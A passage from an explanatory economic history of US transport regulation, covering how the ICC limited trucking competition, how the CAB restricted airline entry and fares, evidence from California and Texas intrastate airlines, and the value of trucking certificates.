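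Critics probably exaggerated how much the rules caused trucks to run empty. One study claimed that regulated trucks returned empty about 38 per cent of the time, and manufacturers' own trucks more than 62 per cent. A 1976 ICC survey of interstate highways found that regulated trucks drove 16.2 per cent of their miles empty and private trucks 27.3 per cent. Many of those miles would have been empty under any rules, since some regions send out more freight than they receive and specialised trucks, such as petrol tankers, cannot carry most other goods on the return trip.

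### Setting rates together

Certificates kept competitors out, but the carriers that held them could still undercut each other. Rate bureaus discouraged this. After 1935, truckers had to file every rate with the ICC, and they organised regional bureaus to prepare and publish the filings. Members also used the bureaus to agree on rates, which in most industries would be illegal price-fixing. In the 1940s the Justice Department began to prosecute. Congress responded by passing the Reed-Bulwinkle Act of 1948 over President Truman's veto. The act exempted bureau agreements from the antitrust laws if the ICC approved them.

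The 1948 Act guaranteed each bureau member the right to set its own rate. But a carrier that wanted to charge less than its bureau's rate usually had the bureau publish the cut, and the bureau told the other members before filing it. Breen explains that this let rivals match the lower rate before it took effect. Carriers had little reason to propose a cut, because it would win few customers if every rival offered the same rate from the first day.

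Rivals who wanted to stop a rate cut could protest to the ICC. Moore says the commission normally suspended a trucking rate when a competitor protested, and rejected it if it fell below the commission's estimate of the full cost of the service. Reason describes a case in which someone filed a rate for hauling yak fat as a joke. No one shipped yak fat, but competitors protested and the ICC disallowed the rate.

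The ICC argued that the rate bureaus gave shippers a place to comment on proposed rates and saved the agency from dealing with thousands of separate carriers. Neither service required competitors to vote on prices, and a printer could have published the tariffs. The ICC's chairman told a Senate subcommittee in 1977 that the bureaus did not completely control rates, because their territories overlapped and some competed. He also warned that without them large shippers would force rates down and small shippers would have to make up the difference. That warning deserves more weight, and evidence from farm goods can help assess it.

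### How the ICC kept rail rates up

The ICC, which could still set minimum rail rates, also resisted railroads' attempts to cut their rates to compete with trucks and barges. In 1940 Congress gave the ICC authority over many water carriers and told it to preserve the "inherent advantages" of each kind of transport. In protecting those advantages, the ICC could easily end up giving each kind of carrier a share of the traffic.

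A minimum rate based on full cost especially hurts railroads. As an invented example, suppose that carrying one more ton of steel costs a railroad $5, or $8 including a share of the cost of the track. A barge can carry it for a total of $6. The railroad offers to carry it for $5.75, which is cheaper for the customer and leaves 75 cents towards the track. If the regulator requires the railroad to charge at least $8, the barge keeps the business and can charge nearly $8. The track costs the same to maintain, but the railroad has less traffic to pay for it.

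A trucker loses less under the same rule, because most of a trucker's costs rise and fall with the number of trips.

In a 1962 message to Congress, which Sequin quotes, President Kennedy complained that some carriers had to charge rates that were high in relation to cost "in order to shelter competing carriers". Railroads lost traffic to trucks. They had once carried most new cars, for example, but by 1960 they carried less than 10 per cent. Sequin blames ICC rate policies that deprived the railroads of their cost advantage, but says that the railroads were slow to understand the threat from trucks and did not protest. They began to recover some of the traffic around 1960, after cutting their rates and introducing railcars that carried automobiles on several levels.

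### What happened when farm goods left regulation

Farmers had enough influence in 1935 to keep their freight out of the system. The Act exempted trucks carrying livestock, fish and unprocessed farm products, but it did not say where processing began. An ICC booklet later took 27 pages to explain which goods qualified. Untreated wooden poles qualified, but treated ones did not.

Courts settled some of the disputes in the 1950s, and their rulings created something close to an experiment. In June 1953 a federal court in Iowa ruled that fresh dressed poultry was exempt (Snitzler and Byrne, *Interstate Trucking of Fresh and Frozen Poultry under Agricultural Exemption*). The ICC still ordered a trucking company, Frozen Food Express, to stop hauling fresh and frozen poultry without a certificate, after three other truckers complained. In 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court held that both were exempt, and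 the same year the courts exempted frozen fruit and vegetables.

Moore reports that, after poultry became exempt from the Commission's trucking regulations, the Department of Agriculture found that truck rates had fallen by an average of 33 per cent for fresh poultry and 36 per cent for frozen poultry.

The USDA's later study, *Interstate Trucking of Frozen Fruits and Vegetables under Agricultural Exemption*, is more informative because it also tracked rail rates. Researchers interviewed 107 processors and 55 trucking firms, and compared rates in 1955 and 1957 from 166 places to 12 large markets. Truck rates fell by 19 per cent on average. On the same routes, rail rates, which the ICC still regulated, rose by 6 to 14 per cent. Truck rates therefore fell because of a change specific to trucking, probably the end of regulation.

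Processors also thought service had improved. They complained that regulated truckers were unwilling to take less than a full truckload, and praised exempt truckers for doing so. Many expected small buyers to lose service if regulation returned. At least for frozen food, this contradicts the ICC's claim that small shippers needed its protection. Processors did complain that exempt truckers were harder to find, carried less insurance and needed checking before being hired.

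GAO lists several criticisms of the poultry study: it did not establish that shippers actually paid the quoted rates, it ignored a possible slump in the poultry business, and it contained arithmetic errors. A slump cannot explain the results for frozen fruit and vegetables, since their production rose 13 per cent between 1955 and 1957. But frozen food is only one kind of freight, and two years is a short time. Some of the newcomers may have been charging rates too low to sustain.

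These limitations matter most when someone applies the results to all freight. Moore used the farm studies to estimate that regulation cost the country between $3.2 billion and $8.9 billion a year in 1968 dollars. The ICC replied in 1976 that regulating trucks and railroads produced a net benefit of up to $4.4 billion, an estimate that assumed rates would rise without regulation. Neither total is reliable, but the farm evidence makes the ICC's assumption hard to accept, because rates fell when regulation ended for these goods.

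In 1958, Congress put frozen fruit and vegetables back under regulation to help regulated truckers recover the traffic they had lost. Another grandfather clause let truckers already hauling these goods get ICC authority to continue.

### Why were the railroads failing?

The railroads had campaigned for the 1935 Act, and the ICC kept thousands of trucking firms out of the market. Even so, trucks increased their share of intercity freight from less than 10 per cent in the mid-1930s to 22 per cent in 1975, and Penn Central, the largest railroad in the country, went bankrupt in June 1970. These outcomes are hard to reconcile with the view that the ICC served the railroads.

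The ICC could not stop manufacturers from buying their own trucks, and high regulated rates gave them a reason to do so. By 1975, unregulated trucks carried more than half of all truck freight between cities. The railroads might have won back some of this traffic by lowering their rates, but the ICC often kept them from doing so. They also still needed its permission to abandon a line. *Sunsetting the ICC* notes that Congress had chosen in 1935 to regulate trucks as well rather than to regulate railroads less.

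The ICC prevented railroads from competing for freight, so it is unlikely to have been run for their benefit. Truckers with ICC certificates seem to have benefited more, although they did not always think so. According to Ernst, truckers who had once thought the ICC did more good than harm were demanding by the early 1950s that Congress break it up.

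## How did the Civil Aeronautics Board limit competition among airlines?

The CAB kept new airlines off the main routes, decided which existing airlines could fly where, and discouraged them from undercutting each other's fares. It had no power to stop them from adding flights, so they competed by flying more often. This left their planes emptier, and most earned only modest profits.

### Regulating and promoting the airlines

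The Post Office began paying private airlines to carry mail in the 1920s, sometimes paying them more than it expected to earn from the mail. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) recounts that the postmaster general later encouraged large national firms to coordinate their bids for these contracts. Congress censured the practice and in 1934 gave the ICC oversight of the industry, mainly out of concern about excessive rates and profits.

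In the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, Congress told a new agency to work for "the promotion, encouragement and development of civil aeronautics". The agency could prescribe minimum fares and set mail payments high enough, together with an airline's other revenue, to maintain and develop its service.

Promoting an industry and regulating it can conflict. An agency responsible for the growth of air travel has reason to see an airline's bankruptcy as its own failure. The simplest way to prevent a bankruptcy is to keep competitors away.

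Airlines seem to have wanted limits on competition. Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, says that Congress passed the Act largely because the industry asked for it, to protect existing airlines from newcomers, and that the trucking law of 1935 served as a model. Levine favoured deregulation, but Borenstein and Rose also conclude that the industry succeeded in getting a protective system. If they are right, the airlines' influence began with the statute, before the agency had decided any cases.

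### No new trunk airlines

Sixteen large interstate carriers, known as trunk airlines, received certificates under the grandfather clause. Air traffic then grew by about 14 to 16 per cent a year until the late 1970s, but the Board never admitted another trunk airline. Mergers had reduced the sixteen to ten by the mid-1970s. (Some counts give eleven, apparently because they include Pan American.)

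*The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, an enthusiasts' history from Yesterday's Airlines, reports that more than 75 airlines outside the trunk group had applied for trunk routes since 1950 and that the Board approved none of them. Counts that start in 1938 put the number of applicants at nearly a hundred.

The applicants the Board turned away included the non-scheduled airlines, which flew irregular services without the trunk airlines' certificates. By 1948 several were carrying passengers across the country, but none of the non-scheduled airlines became a trunk airline. A business student's research paper, *The Advantages of Free Market Conditions over Economic Regulation* (Jefferson, 1974), lists the cities they proposed to serve in 1950 if the Board gave them scheduled status.

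The Board did not give the established airlines everything they wanted, however. In 1956 they joined several railroads in asking a federal court to review its latest order on the non-scheduled carriers. Judge Prettyman (1956), in *Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd*, described the case as one of a long series. The airlines probably would not have sued if the Board had shut these competitors down.

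During and after the Second World War, the Board also gave in to pressure and granted certificates to local service airlines, which connected smaller communities to the main network. It mostly kept them off routes where they would compete with the trunk airlines, and in 1978 they still accounted for less than 10 per cent of domestic traffic.

### How the Board awarded routes

Existing airlines also needed permission to expand. According to Borenstein and Rose, a trunk airline that wanted to enter another's route had to show that its entry would not harm the incumbent. The ICC applied a similar test to new truckers.

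Even in its early decisions, the agency controlled airline routes down to individual stops. In June 1940, the Civil Aeronautics Authority let United add a stop at Red Bluff, California, but not at five other towns in the state. It let Pennsylvania-Central add Erie but not Youngstown, which it thought would fit better on another existing route.

The Civil Aeronautics Board sometimes ruled against incumbents that objected to a rival's plans. It allowed United and Western to share sleeper planes between Los Angeles and the east, although TWA (then Transcontinental & Western Air) claimed that the plan would endanger its existence. But it refused to let United take over Western, because United would then have dominated the West Coast. The board said it wanted to avoid both monopoly and "the evils of unrestrained competition".

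In practice this meant very few airlines on each route. In 1958 a single airline had at least 90 per cent of the traffic in 23 of the hundred largest city-to-city markets, and two airlines together had that share in another 57. In the early 1970s the Board almost stopped awarding new routes, a policy known as the route moratorium.

### Why were profits so modest?

The Board approved general fare increases that the airlines requested and usually disallowed discounts. Levine points out that it rarely had to prescribe a minimum fare, because airlines generally withdrew a proposed cut once the Board suspended it for investigation. Airlines competing on a route therefore charged essentially the same fare, according to GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977).

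Airlines did well in the mid-1950s and mid-1960s, but the industry as a whole earned little or lost money before and after each of those periods, despite high fares, rapid growth and no new competitors. Jordan (1975) explains in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* that the Board controlled fares and entry but did not assign each airline a share of the traffic. Airlines competed for those shares with newer planes, better meals and, above all, more flights.

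In 1974, the economists George Douglas and James Miller explained why fixed fares give airlines a reason to add flights even to routes that already have enough. Most of the passengers an airline gains by adding a flight come from its rivals, and an airline that offers most of the flights on a route gets a larger share of the passengers than of the flights.

In this example, whose figures are also invented, the two incumbents on the Kansas City–Denver route both charge $40. Each plane has 100 seats, and a flight costs $1,800, including a normal return to investors, however many people are on it. An airline therefore breaks even on a flight with 45 passengers. The route has 360 passengers a day.

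| Flights per day | Passengers per day | Daily profit above a normal return |
|---|---|---|
| A flies 3, B flies 3 | A 180, B 180 | A $1,800, B $1,800 |
| A flies 4, B flies 3 | A 230, B 130 | A $2,000, B loses $200 |
| A flies 4, B flies 4 | A 180, B 180 | Both zero |

When airlines A and B run three flights each, every flight carries 60 passengers at a cost of $30 per passenger, and the airlines keep the other $10 of each $40 fare as rent. A adds a fourth flight because it gains $200 by doing so. B then loses money until it adds a fourth flight too. Each plane now carries 45 passengers, and the cost per passenger rises to $40, which eliminates the rent. If only one airline went back to three flights, it would lose $200 a day.

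If the Board responds by raising the fare to $45, a flight breaks even with only 40 passengers, so the airlines can afford to add flights again. Economists called this the ratchet effect. Levine describes it as a contest between efficient and inefficient airlines. The efficient ones could afford more frequent flights and roomier seating, and the others had to match them. When the weaker airlines' profits fell, they asked for a fare increase, which the Board granted. This cycle could repeat until higher fares drove away so many passengers that total revenue fell.

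The record fits this explanation. The load factor, or share of seats filled, was 60 per cent in May 1940 but fell below 50 per cent in the early 1970s. The waste was greater than these figures suggest, because airlines installed fewer seats than their planes could hold. Levine estimated that the trunk airlines' load factor for the year to August 1975, reported as 53 per cent, would have been about 39 per cent with the seating he expected in an unregulated industry.

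Buying and replacing so many planes was expensive. Jordan estimated, in what he called a rough calculation, that if the trunk airlines filled 25 per cent more seats per flight and kept each jet for 17.5 years instead of 14, they would save about $315 million a year, or $1.90 per passenger, on replacing aircraft alone. They would also save on fuel, crews and maintenance.

Passengers did get something for this money, since frequent flights save time and many people like having an empty seat next to them. But Douglas and Miller found that, except on fairly short routes with only one airline, planes were emptier than reasonable estimates of the value of passengers' time could justify. Passengers who would have accepted a fuller plane for a lower fare could not choose one. The Board even refused to let airlines charge less for flights on older, slower aircraft.

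### Agreements to fly less

The Board could not limit flights itself, but it could approve agreements between airlines, and its approval protected those agreements from the antitrust laws. It approved a scheme under which airlines insured each other against strikes. In the early 1970s it also approved capacity agreements, in which large airlines serving the same route jointly reduced their flights. For flights between New York and San Juan, it approved a load factor of 75 per cent in the peak season and 65 per cent the rest of the year.

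Of all the Board's policies, this one came closest to running a cartel. An agreement like this could return airlines A and B to three flights each. That would reduce waste, but unless the Board also cut the fare, passengers would still pay $40 for fewer flights and the airlines would keep the $10.

### The fare investigation

The Board's other response was the Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation, which ran from 1970 to 1974. Douglas and Miller (1974), in *The CAB's Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation*, describe it as only the second general inquiry into airline pricing in the Board's 35 years. They were expert witnesses for the Department of Transportation, which argued that fares should depend entirely on cost.

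The Board largely agreed. A flight's cost per mile falls with distance, but coach fares per mile had fallen less steeply, so long trips brought in more relative to their cost than short ones. The new formula tied fares more closely to the cost of flying each distance. The Board based it on a 12 per cent return on investment and assumed that airlines filled 55 per cent of their seats.

The Board's formula set fares as if 55 per cent of seats were filled, which was meant to keep airlines from adding flights and passing the cost of the empty seats on to passengers. Suppose a flight costs $22 per seat, including the 12 per cent return. At a load factor of 55 per cent, each passenger must pay $40 to cover the cost. If the airlines add flights until only half the seats are full, the cost per passenger rises to $44, but the fare stays at $40 and the airlines bear the difference. The formula gave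 airlines little reason to fill more than 55 per cent of their seats, though, because an airline with fuller planes earned a surplus at the fixed fare, and its rivals could still add flights to compete for it.

The Board also wanted fare differences between classes of service to match differences in cost. Continental sold an economy ticket that was the same as coach without the free meal, and wanted to charge 85 per cent of the coach fare for it. An administrative law judge recommended 90 per cent, but the Board decided in 1974 that the meal was worth $4 and that economy could be no more than $4 cheaper than coach.

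Continental argued that lower fares would attract people who could not afford coach, and that it already had spare seats. The Board answered, as Judge Leventhal (1977) explained in *Continental Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, that the costs per unit of output of an airline the size of a trunk carrier did not fall as it grew. If cheap tickets brought in more passengers, the airline would eventually have to let its flights become more crowded or buy more planes, which coach passengers would help pay for. The Board therefore allowed discounts only for 18 months or less, and only when they would bring in enough new traffic to cover their cost and the loss of full-fare customers.

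The Board had a point about fairness, since coach and economy passengers got nearly the same service. Its argument about cost was weaker, because a fuller plane costs less per passenger even if a larger airline is no more efficient than a smaller one. The Board counted the crowding as a harm to coach passengers but gave little weight to the lower fares that fuller planes could allow.

The court accepted the Board's approach as reasonable, noting that Congress had wanted the agency to prevent rate wars. Leventhal wrote that the Board could set rules for price competition "so that one carrier does not imperil general industry performance". The Board did not have to let Continental charge less, even though the airline was willing to take the risk.

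### Did busy routes pay for small towns?

The Board's best defence was that competition would have endangered both the airlines' finances and service to small towns. The Board did keep the industry stable. When a trunk airline was failing, the Board could approve a merger with a stronger one, as when Delta absorbed Northeast in 1972. Levine, a critic of the system, called the stability of the airlines' capital and management "extraordinary". Investors and managers benefited most, but passengers also had less reason to fear that their airline would suddenly stop flying.

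Certificates also obliged airlines to provide a minimum level of service. The Board relied partly on cross-subsidy to fund unprofitable service, with airlines charging some customers more than cost so that others could pay less. It gave profitable new routes to financially weak airlines and, as a reward, to airlines that served less profitable places. Borenstein and Rose note that this practice weakened the incentive to cut costs, since a struggling airline could hope for a good route and a successful one might get a bad one.

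The size of the cross-subsidy is harder to determine. Before the fare investigation, long-distance coach passengers paid more relative to cost than short-distance ones, so they probably helped pay for some short flights. But airlines spent much of the surplus from busy routes on competing in service there, for example by adding flights, which left less money for service to small towns.

Congress and the Board relied on the local service airlines to serve smaller communities, but these airlines also needed direct government subsidies. By the mid-1960s the subsidies had grown so much that political pressure led the Board to let the local service airlines fly some of the busier trunk routes. High trunk fares were evidently not covering the cost of small-town service. Any large cross-subsidy would most likely have come from routes with only one airline, which did not have to spend its surplus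 on matching a rival's flights.

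## Did federal regulation raise air fares?

Federal regulation almost certainly raised air fares. From 1969 to 1974, interstate fares were probably a fifth to a half higher on average than efficient airlines would have needed to charge. On some routes they were about double what airlines outside the Board's control charged. Most of the difference paid for emptier planes and other extra costs, and little of it became profit. The evidence comes mainly from California and Texas, where airlines that flew only within the state did not need the Board's approval for their fares.

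### Flights outside the Board's control

The Board's authority depended on the passenger's whole journey. On a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, someone who had connected from New York was an interstate passenger, while someone flying only between the two cities was not. An airline that carried only passengers traveling within one state needed no certificate from the Board, although federal safety rules still covered its planes and pilots.

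Only a few states had large cities far enough apart to support an intrastate airline. California was the most important. Its utilities commission could investigate fares, but until 1965 it had no power over which airlines could fly or where.

### Half-price flights in California

In 1949 several new airlines offered flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco for $9.95 or $9.99, while the established airlines charged between $19.15 and $21.05. The California Public Utilities Commission held hearings to decide whether the new fares were reasonable. The newcomers flew older, slower planes and fitted more seats into them. They carried about 2,000 passengers in January 1949 and about 20,000 a month by the end of the year. An engineer on the commission's staff estimated that 41 per cent of these passengers would otherwise have stayed at home or used private transport, and that 34 per cent had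 switched from other airlines.

The engineer calculated that the newcomers as a group earned 22.7 per cent on their investment after tax, though only two of them could have earned more than 10 per cent under normal operations. In March 1950 the commission found the fares reasonable. It also warned that more flights would probably weaken existing airlines and bus and rail services without making money for the new airlines. The CAB rejected applicants on much the same grounds, but California law did not allow the commission to do so.

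Some of the newcomers failed, but Pacific Southwest Airlines, which began in 1949 with a leased DC-3, was by 1956 the leading airline flying only within California. Jefferson reports that it charged $9.99 from 1954 to 1958, when interstate airlines charged $13.50 on the same route. In 1959 it introduced the Electra, a faster turboprop, and still undercut the interstate airlines. Its share of traffic between Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area rose from 20 per cent in 1959 to 45 per cent in 1962, according to evidence in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 67077*. Between 1961 and 1962 its passengers increased from 473,230 to 731,787, while United's fell from 599,100 to 429,250.

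Interstate airlines could also lower their fares for local passengers. In August 1963 Western cut its Electra fare between Los Angeles and San Francisco from $16.95 to $13.50 to match Pacific Southwest, and its traffic on those flights doubled within a month. Western did not cut its fares at Oakland and Long Beach, and when both cities complained, it answered that it had no competition from Pacific Southwest there.

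Californians could also pay less to fly on a slower plane. A mid-1960s advertisement mentioned in the Los Angeles Times' *Fun Times and Bargain Prices* offered the trip for $11.50 on an Electra or $13.50 on a Boeing 727 jet. Interstate passengers also sometimes had cheap flights on older planes. Jefferson reports that in 1961 Eastern used some of its older aircraft for a low-cost service from New York, at first charging $10.91 to Boston and $12.73 to Washington.

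### Southwest Airlines in Texas

Southwest Airlines tried the same approach in Texas. Certificated airlines fought it in the courts, and it carried no passengers until June 1971. Braniff and Texas International also complained to the Board that Southwest's flights on three routes would hurt interstate airlines. When the Board dismissed their complaints, they asked a federal court to reverse the dismissal, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Texas International Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1972). The dismissal is weak evidence against the view that the Board did whatever incumbents wanted, because the law limited its power to act against flights within one state.

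Texas is useful evidence because, as Judge Wilkey noted in *California v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1978), the state licensed airlines but let competition set their fares. The early 1976 fares in the table come from Levine's *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* The distances are approximate.

| Route and fare | Miles | Fare | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco, state fare | 340 | $22.50 | 6.6 |
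| Los Angeles–San Francisco, CAB fare | 340 | $44 | 12.9 |
| Boston–Washington, CAB fare | 400 | $51 | 12.8 |
| Dallas–San Antonio, Southwest, nights and weekends | 250 | $15 | 6.0 |
| Dallas–San Antonio, Southwest, working hours | 250 | $25 | 10.0 |
| Dallas–San Antonio, CAB fare | 250 | $37 | 14.8 |

### Were these routes unusual?

Levine drew attention to the California airlines in 1965, when their fares were about half those of certificated airlines. William Jordan's 1970 book compared California's routes with those between Boston, New York and Washington. According to Reason's *Trends* (1973), he concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 per cent lower without the CAB. By that estimate, actual fares were 47 to 89 per cent higher than they would have been. Jordan gave a similar range to a Senate subcommittee in February 1975, testifying that regulation had let airlines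 charge as much as 50 to 100 per cent more.

Defenders of the Board could reply that California was a special case. Its mild weather meant fewer delays and cancellations, and heavy traffic made it easier to fill planes. Time's *Aviation* (1964) called the route between Los Angeles and San Francisco the world's busiest, with more than 1.8 million passengers in 1963.

But New York–Boston was the second-busiest route, with only about a quarter of a million fewer passengers. Flying that route, about 190 miles, cost $24 in 1973, while the much longer trip between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost $16.50 the following year. Heavy traffic alone evidently did not produce low fares. Low fares also helped to create the traffic, as the 1949 figures show. When rivals objected to one of Pacific Southwest's later applications, the airline told the California Public Utilities Commission (1967) that they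 had made the same objections in every market it entered, and that its arrival had greatly increased traffic each time.

Weather is harder to dismiss as an explanation for Pacific Southwest's lower fares. Interstate airlines flying between Los Angeles and San Francisco had the same weather as Pacific Southwest, but the CAB set their fares by a national formula, which had to cover the cost of flying in places with snow and crowded airports. A better test of whether regulation raised fares would start with the interstate airlines' own costs.

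### Estimating fares from costs

The Berkeley economist Theodore Keeler ran such a test in 1972. He took the trunk airlines' costs for 1967–69 and changed the features he thought regulation had distorted. In his model, airlines filled 60 per cent of their seats, offered only coach class, fitted seats about as densely as Pacific Southwest did, and used efficient aircraft on the distances they were designed for. They also earned a normal pre-tax return of 12 per cent on capital. For each of 30 busy routes, he calculated the fare that would just cover these costs and compared it with the lowest regular daytime fare. The published fares were between 20 and 95 per cent higher.

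Keeler also tried his model on routes within California and, according to Reason, predicted their fares quite accurately. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because he had used Pacific Southwest's experience to build it.

The Senate subcommittee asked GAO to check his work. GAO reproduced his results, then extended them to less busy routes and allowed for discounts and first-class seats. It also replaced parts of his cost model with the Board's own, which made its estimates more cautious, particularly for short routes. Actual fares exceeded its estimates by 52 per cent in 1969 and 22 per cent in 1974. At the estimated fares, passengers would have saved between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion a year, although some would have had more crowded planes and fewer flights to choose from.

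GAO assumed that airlines could fill 60 per cent of their seats on every route. The Board doubted this, while Jordan thought the figure too low. Keeler himself warned that 60 per cent might be unrealistic on quieter routes. The Board and the economist George Douglas also thought airlines needed a higher return than the 10.5 per cent before tax that GAO used. GAO recalculated its results, changing one assumption at a time.

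| Assumption | How far actual fares exceeded the estimates, 1969–74 |
|---|---|
| GAO's main estimate | 22–52% |
| Airlines fill only as many coach seats as they actually did (52–59%) | 19–39% |
| Airlines fill 72% of seats, as Pacific Southwest did in 1960–65 | 39–72% |
| Planes keep the trunk airlines' actual number of seats | 6–39% |
| Airlines earn 18% on capital before tax | 13–40% |

Seating mattered most in some years, but no single change removed the gap. Several together might have removed it by 1974. However, this assumes that airlines free to compete on price would have kept flying planes as empty and with as few seats as before. Jordan's evidence from California suggests they would not have.

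### Where did the extra money go?

Most interstate airlines charged high fares but earned modest profits, so the extra money must have gone mainly to cover higher costs. The difference between the two Los Angeles–San Francisco fares in early 1976 shows roughly which costs were higher. The table starts with the CAB fare of $44, treats it as the cost of carrying one passenger, and changes one feature of the airline at a time.

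| Change | Cost per passenger |
|---|---|
| CAB fare, with 55% of seats filled | $44.00 |
| Fill 70% of seats | $34.57 |
| Fit 158 seats instead of 125 | $27.35 |
| Reduce labour from 44.3% to 26.1% of total cost | $20.61 |

The Board's fare formula assumed that 55 per cent of seats would be filled. California's airlines had shown that 70 per cent was feasible. If a flight costs the same however many people are on it, filling 70 per cent of the seats instead of 55 reduces the cost per passenger by about a fifth.

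Denser seating reduces it by another fifth. The trunk airlines typically had 125 seats in a Boeing 727-200, including 22 in first class. Keeler assumed 158, all in coach.

Labour made up 44.3 per cent of the trunk airlines' costs in 1973, but only 26.1 per cent at Air California, another airline that flew only within the state, in most of 1974. At the trunk airlines' share, $27.35 per passenger includes $12.12 for labour and $15.23 for everything else. If the $15.23 stays the same but labour falls to Air California's share of the total, the total falls to $20.61. The saving could come from lower pay, fewer workers per passenger, or both.

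Together these changes more than account for the drop from $44 to $22.50. The savings are probably overstated, because ticketing and some other costs rise with every extra passenger. Air California was also a young company with few long-serving employees. The labour saving also overlaps with the others. Jordan calculated that Pacific Southwest produced about twice as much per employee in 1965 as the average trunk airline, but some of that advantage came from carrying more people on each plane.

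The table has no separate row for heavier traffic because it would save money mainly by filling more seats. Heavier traffic cannot explain all of the saving from fuller seats, however. From 1954 to 1965, California's own airlines filled 71.2 per cent of their seats, while the trunk airlines filled 59.1 per cent of their coach seats across their networks. Jordan also compared the two groups' schedules on California's three main routes, where both faced the same demand, and found that the successful local airlines adjusted theirs more closely to changes in traffic.

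In this calculation, a normal profit is enough to explain the $44 fare. This fits Jordan's conclusion that regulation had raised airlines' costs by as much as their fares. California's experience suggests that many passengers would have preferred a cheaper ticket to the extra room and more frequent flights.

### Did small towns or state regulators explain the gap?

The interstate airlines argued that profits from busy routes had to help pay for unprofitable ones, while an airline like Pacific Southwest could choose the best routes. Levine was sceptical. He recalled American Airlines claiming that it lost money on all its routes between Boston, New York and Washington, and needed higher profits on long flights to make up for it. Yet American flew those routes many times a day, and neither tried to cut back nor asked the Board for permission to leave. His example is a good reason to doubt airlines'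 accounts of their losses, but it is little evidence of what it cost to serve a small town.

California regulated fares too, which complicates the comparison. The state commission could block increases, so low fares might partly reflect a stricter regulator rather than competition alone. In September 1965 the state also gave the commission power over entry, exit, routes and service (La Mond, 1976, *An Evaluation of Intrastate Airline Regulation in California*). By late 1969, according to Jordan, the commission had effectively closed the main routes to new airlines. California's fares in the 1970s therefore came from a market where the state controlled entry, and they cannot show exactly what airlines would have charged in a free market.

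The earlier evidence does not have the same problem with entry, because anyone could start an airline within California before 1965. Jefferson adds that the commission rarely used its power over fares in those years. The Texas government did not set fares at all, yet Southwest charged between 32 and 59 per cent less than the CAB fare from Dallas to San Antonio. Strict state price control is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for the gap.

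### Two fares for the same seat

The federal and state systems eventually conflicted directly. On the same flight within California, an interstate airline might charge a local passenger the low state fare and a passenger connecting from another state the higher CAB fare. Travellers who knew this bought a separate ticket for the part of the trip within California or Texas. The airlines could not easily stop them, because interstate passengers had an incentive to hide the rest of their journey.

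The Board opened an investigation in September 1972. An administrative law judge found that the two fares discriminated against interstate passengers, but thought the difference was justified because interstate airlines had to compete with local ones. In July 1976 the Board overruled him. It found no significant difference in the service passengers received or in the cost of providing it, and ordered interstate airlines to charge both groups the same.

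The Board chose the higher federal fare as the standard, though it let airlines charge less where they needed to match a local competitor. It relied on its national formula and did not take evidence on what flights in California and Texas cost.

California and Texas argued in court that the Board had taken over the states' power to regulate local fares. Judge Wilkey ruled for the Board in 1978. He relied on the Supreme Court's 1914 *Shreveport* decision about railroad rates in Texas, which held that Congress could override a state's rates for local traffic when they discriminated against interstate traffic. Wilkey's court held only that the Board could reasonably use its own formula, and did not decide which fare was closer to an efficient airline's costs.

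The effects depended on whether a route had competition. By the time of the hearing, all the airlines on the competitive routes had filed the lower fare. But only interstate airlines served some isolated communities in California, and passengers there would have to pay the federal fare. One of those airlines, Hughes Airwest, received a federal subsidy of about $9 million a year for serving such places. Wilkey noted that if the airline could charge the higher fares, the government would pay it a smaller subsidy.

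## What did the price of a trucking certificate measure?

The price of a trucking certificate measured what its buyer expected to gain from the ICC's limits on competition. That gain came partly from rates above cost and partly from joining routes that the commission's rules had kept separate. The price did not include drivers' higher wages or what truckers wasted on detours and empty trips, so it understates how much regulation cost shippers.

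### Why would anyone pay for a certificate?

In the 1970s truckers spent millions of dollars a year buying certificates from each other. The ICC maintained that certificates were easy to get, since it approved most applications, and trucking was supposed to earn only a competitive return on its trucks and terminals. If both claims were true, truckers had little reason to buy certificates. They could get them from the commission for the cost of a lawyer, and paying large sums for them would push their returns below what they could earn in another business.

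Kafoglis set out this puzzle in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* in 1977. He was an economist at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that monitored inflation. He answered that regulated trucking earned more than a competitive return, and that certificate buyers were paying for a share of the excess. Economists call this capitalisation, which means that an asset's present price reflects the future rents it is expected to secure.

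Breen gives the general formula. If R is the excess profit a buyer expects in each year and r is the discount rate, meaning the return available on other investments of similar risk, then

Price = R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + R₃/(1 + r)³ + …

When the buyer expects the same excess every year without end, this simplifies to R divided by r.

In Kafoglis's example, a trucker receives a new certificate and invests $80,000 in trucks and other equipment. He would accept a return of 10 per cent, or $8,000 a year, but the ICC allows rates that earn him 12 per cent, or $9,600. Dividing the extra $1,600 a year by 0.10 gives the certificate a value of $16,000.

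Now suppose he sells the business. The buyer pays $80,000 for the equipment and $16,000 for the certificate, and earns $9,600 a year. That is a 12 per cent return on the equipment alone, but 10 per cent on the full $96,000. The buyer earns a normal return, and the seller has collected the future rents in advance.

The ICC also argued in its defence that certificate prices could not raise freight rates, because it did not count certificates among the assets on which truckers could earn a return. Kafoglis largely accepted this, but pointed out that high rates made the certificates valuable. In 1972 the commission's own accountants told truckers that certificates tended to gain value over time, but said they were "undecided as to the underlying cause".

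### How much did truckers pay?

The ICC released figures on 43 sales between 1967 and 1971 in which only the certificate changed hands. The sellers had paid a total of $776,800 and received $3,844,100, after holding the certificates for an average of 10.1 years. That is a gain of 17 per cent a year, or 13 per cent after inflation. Returns varied widely. One certificate cost $5,500 and sold for $340,000 eighteen years later, while another sold for $14,000, the same price its owner had paid 29 years earlier.

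Some larger sales attracted more attention. In 1976 Associated Transport auctioned certificates for $20.6 million, after carrying them on its books at $976,000. The sale price is more useful than the difference between the two figures, which is a poor guide to how fast the certificates had gained value. Truckers recorded only what they had paid for a certificate, and a firm that received one under the grandfather clause had not bought it.

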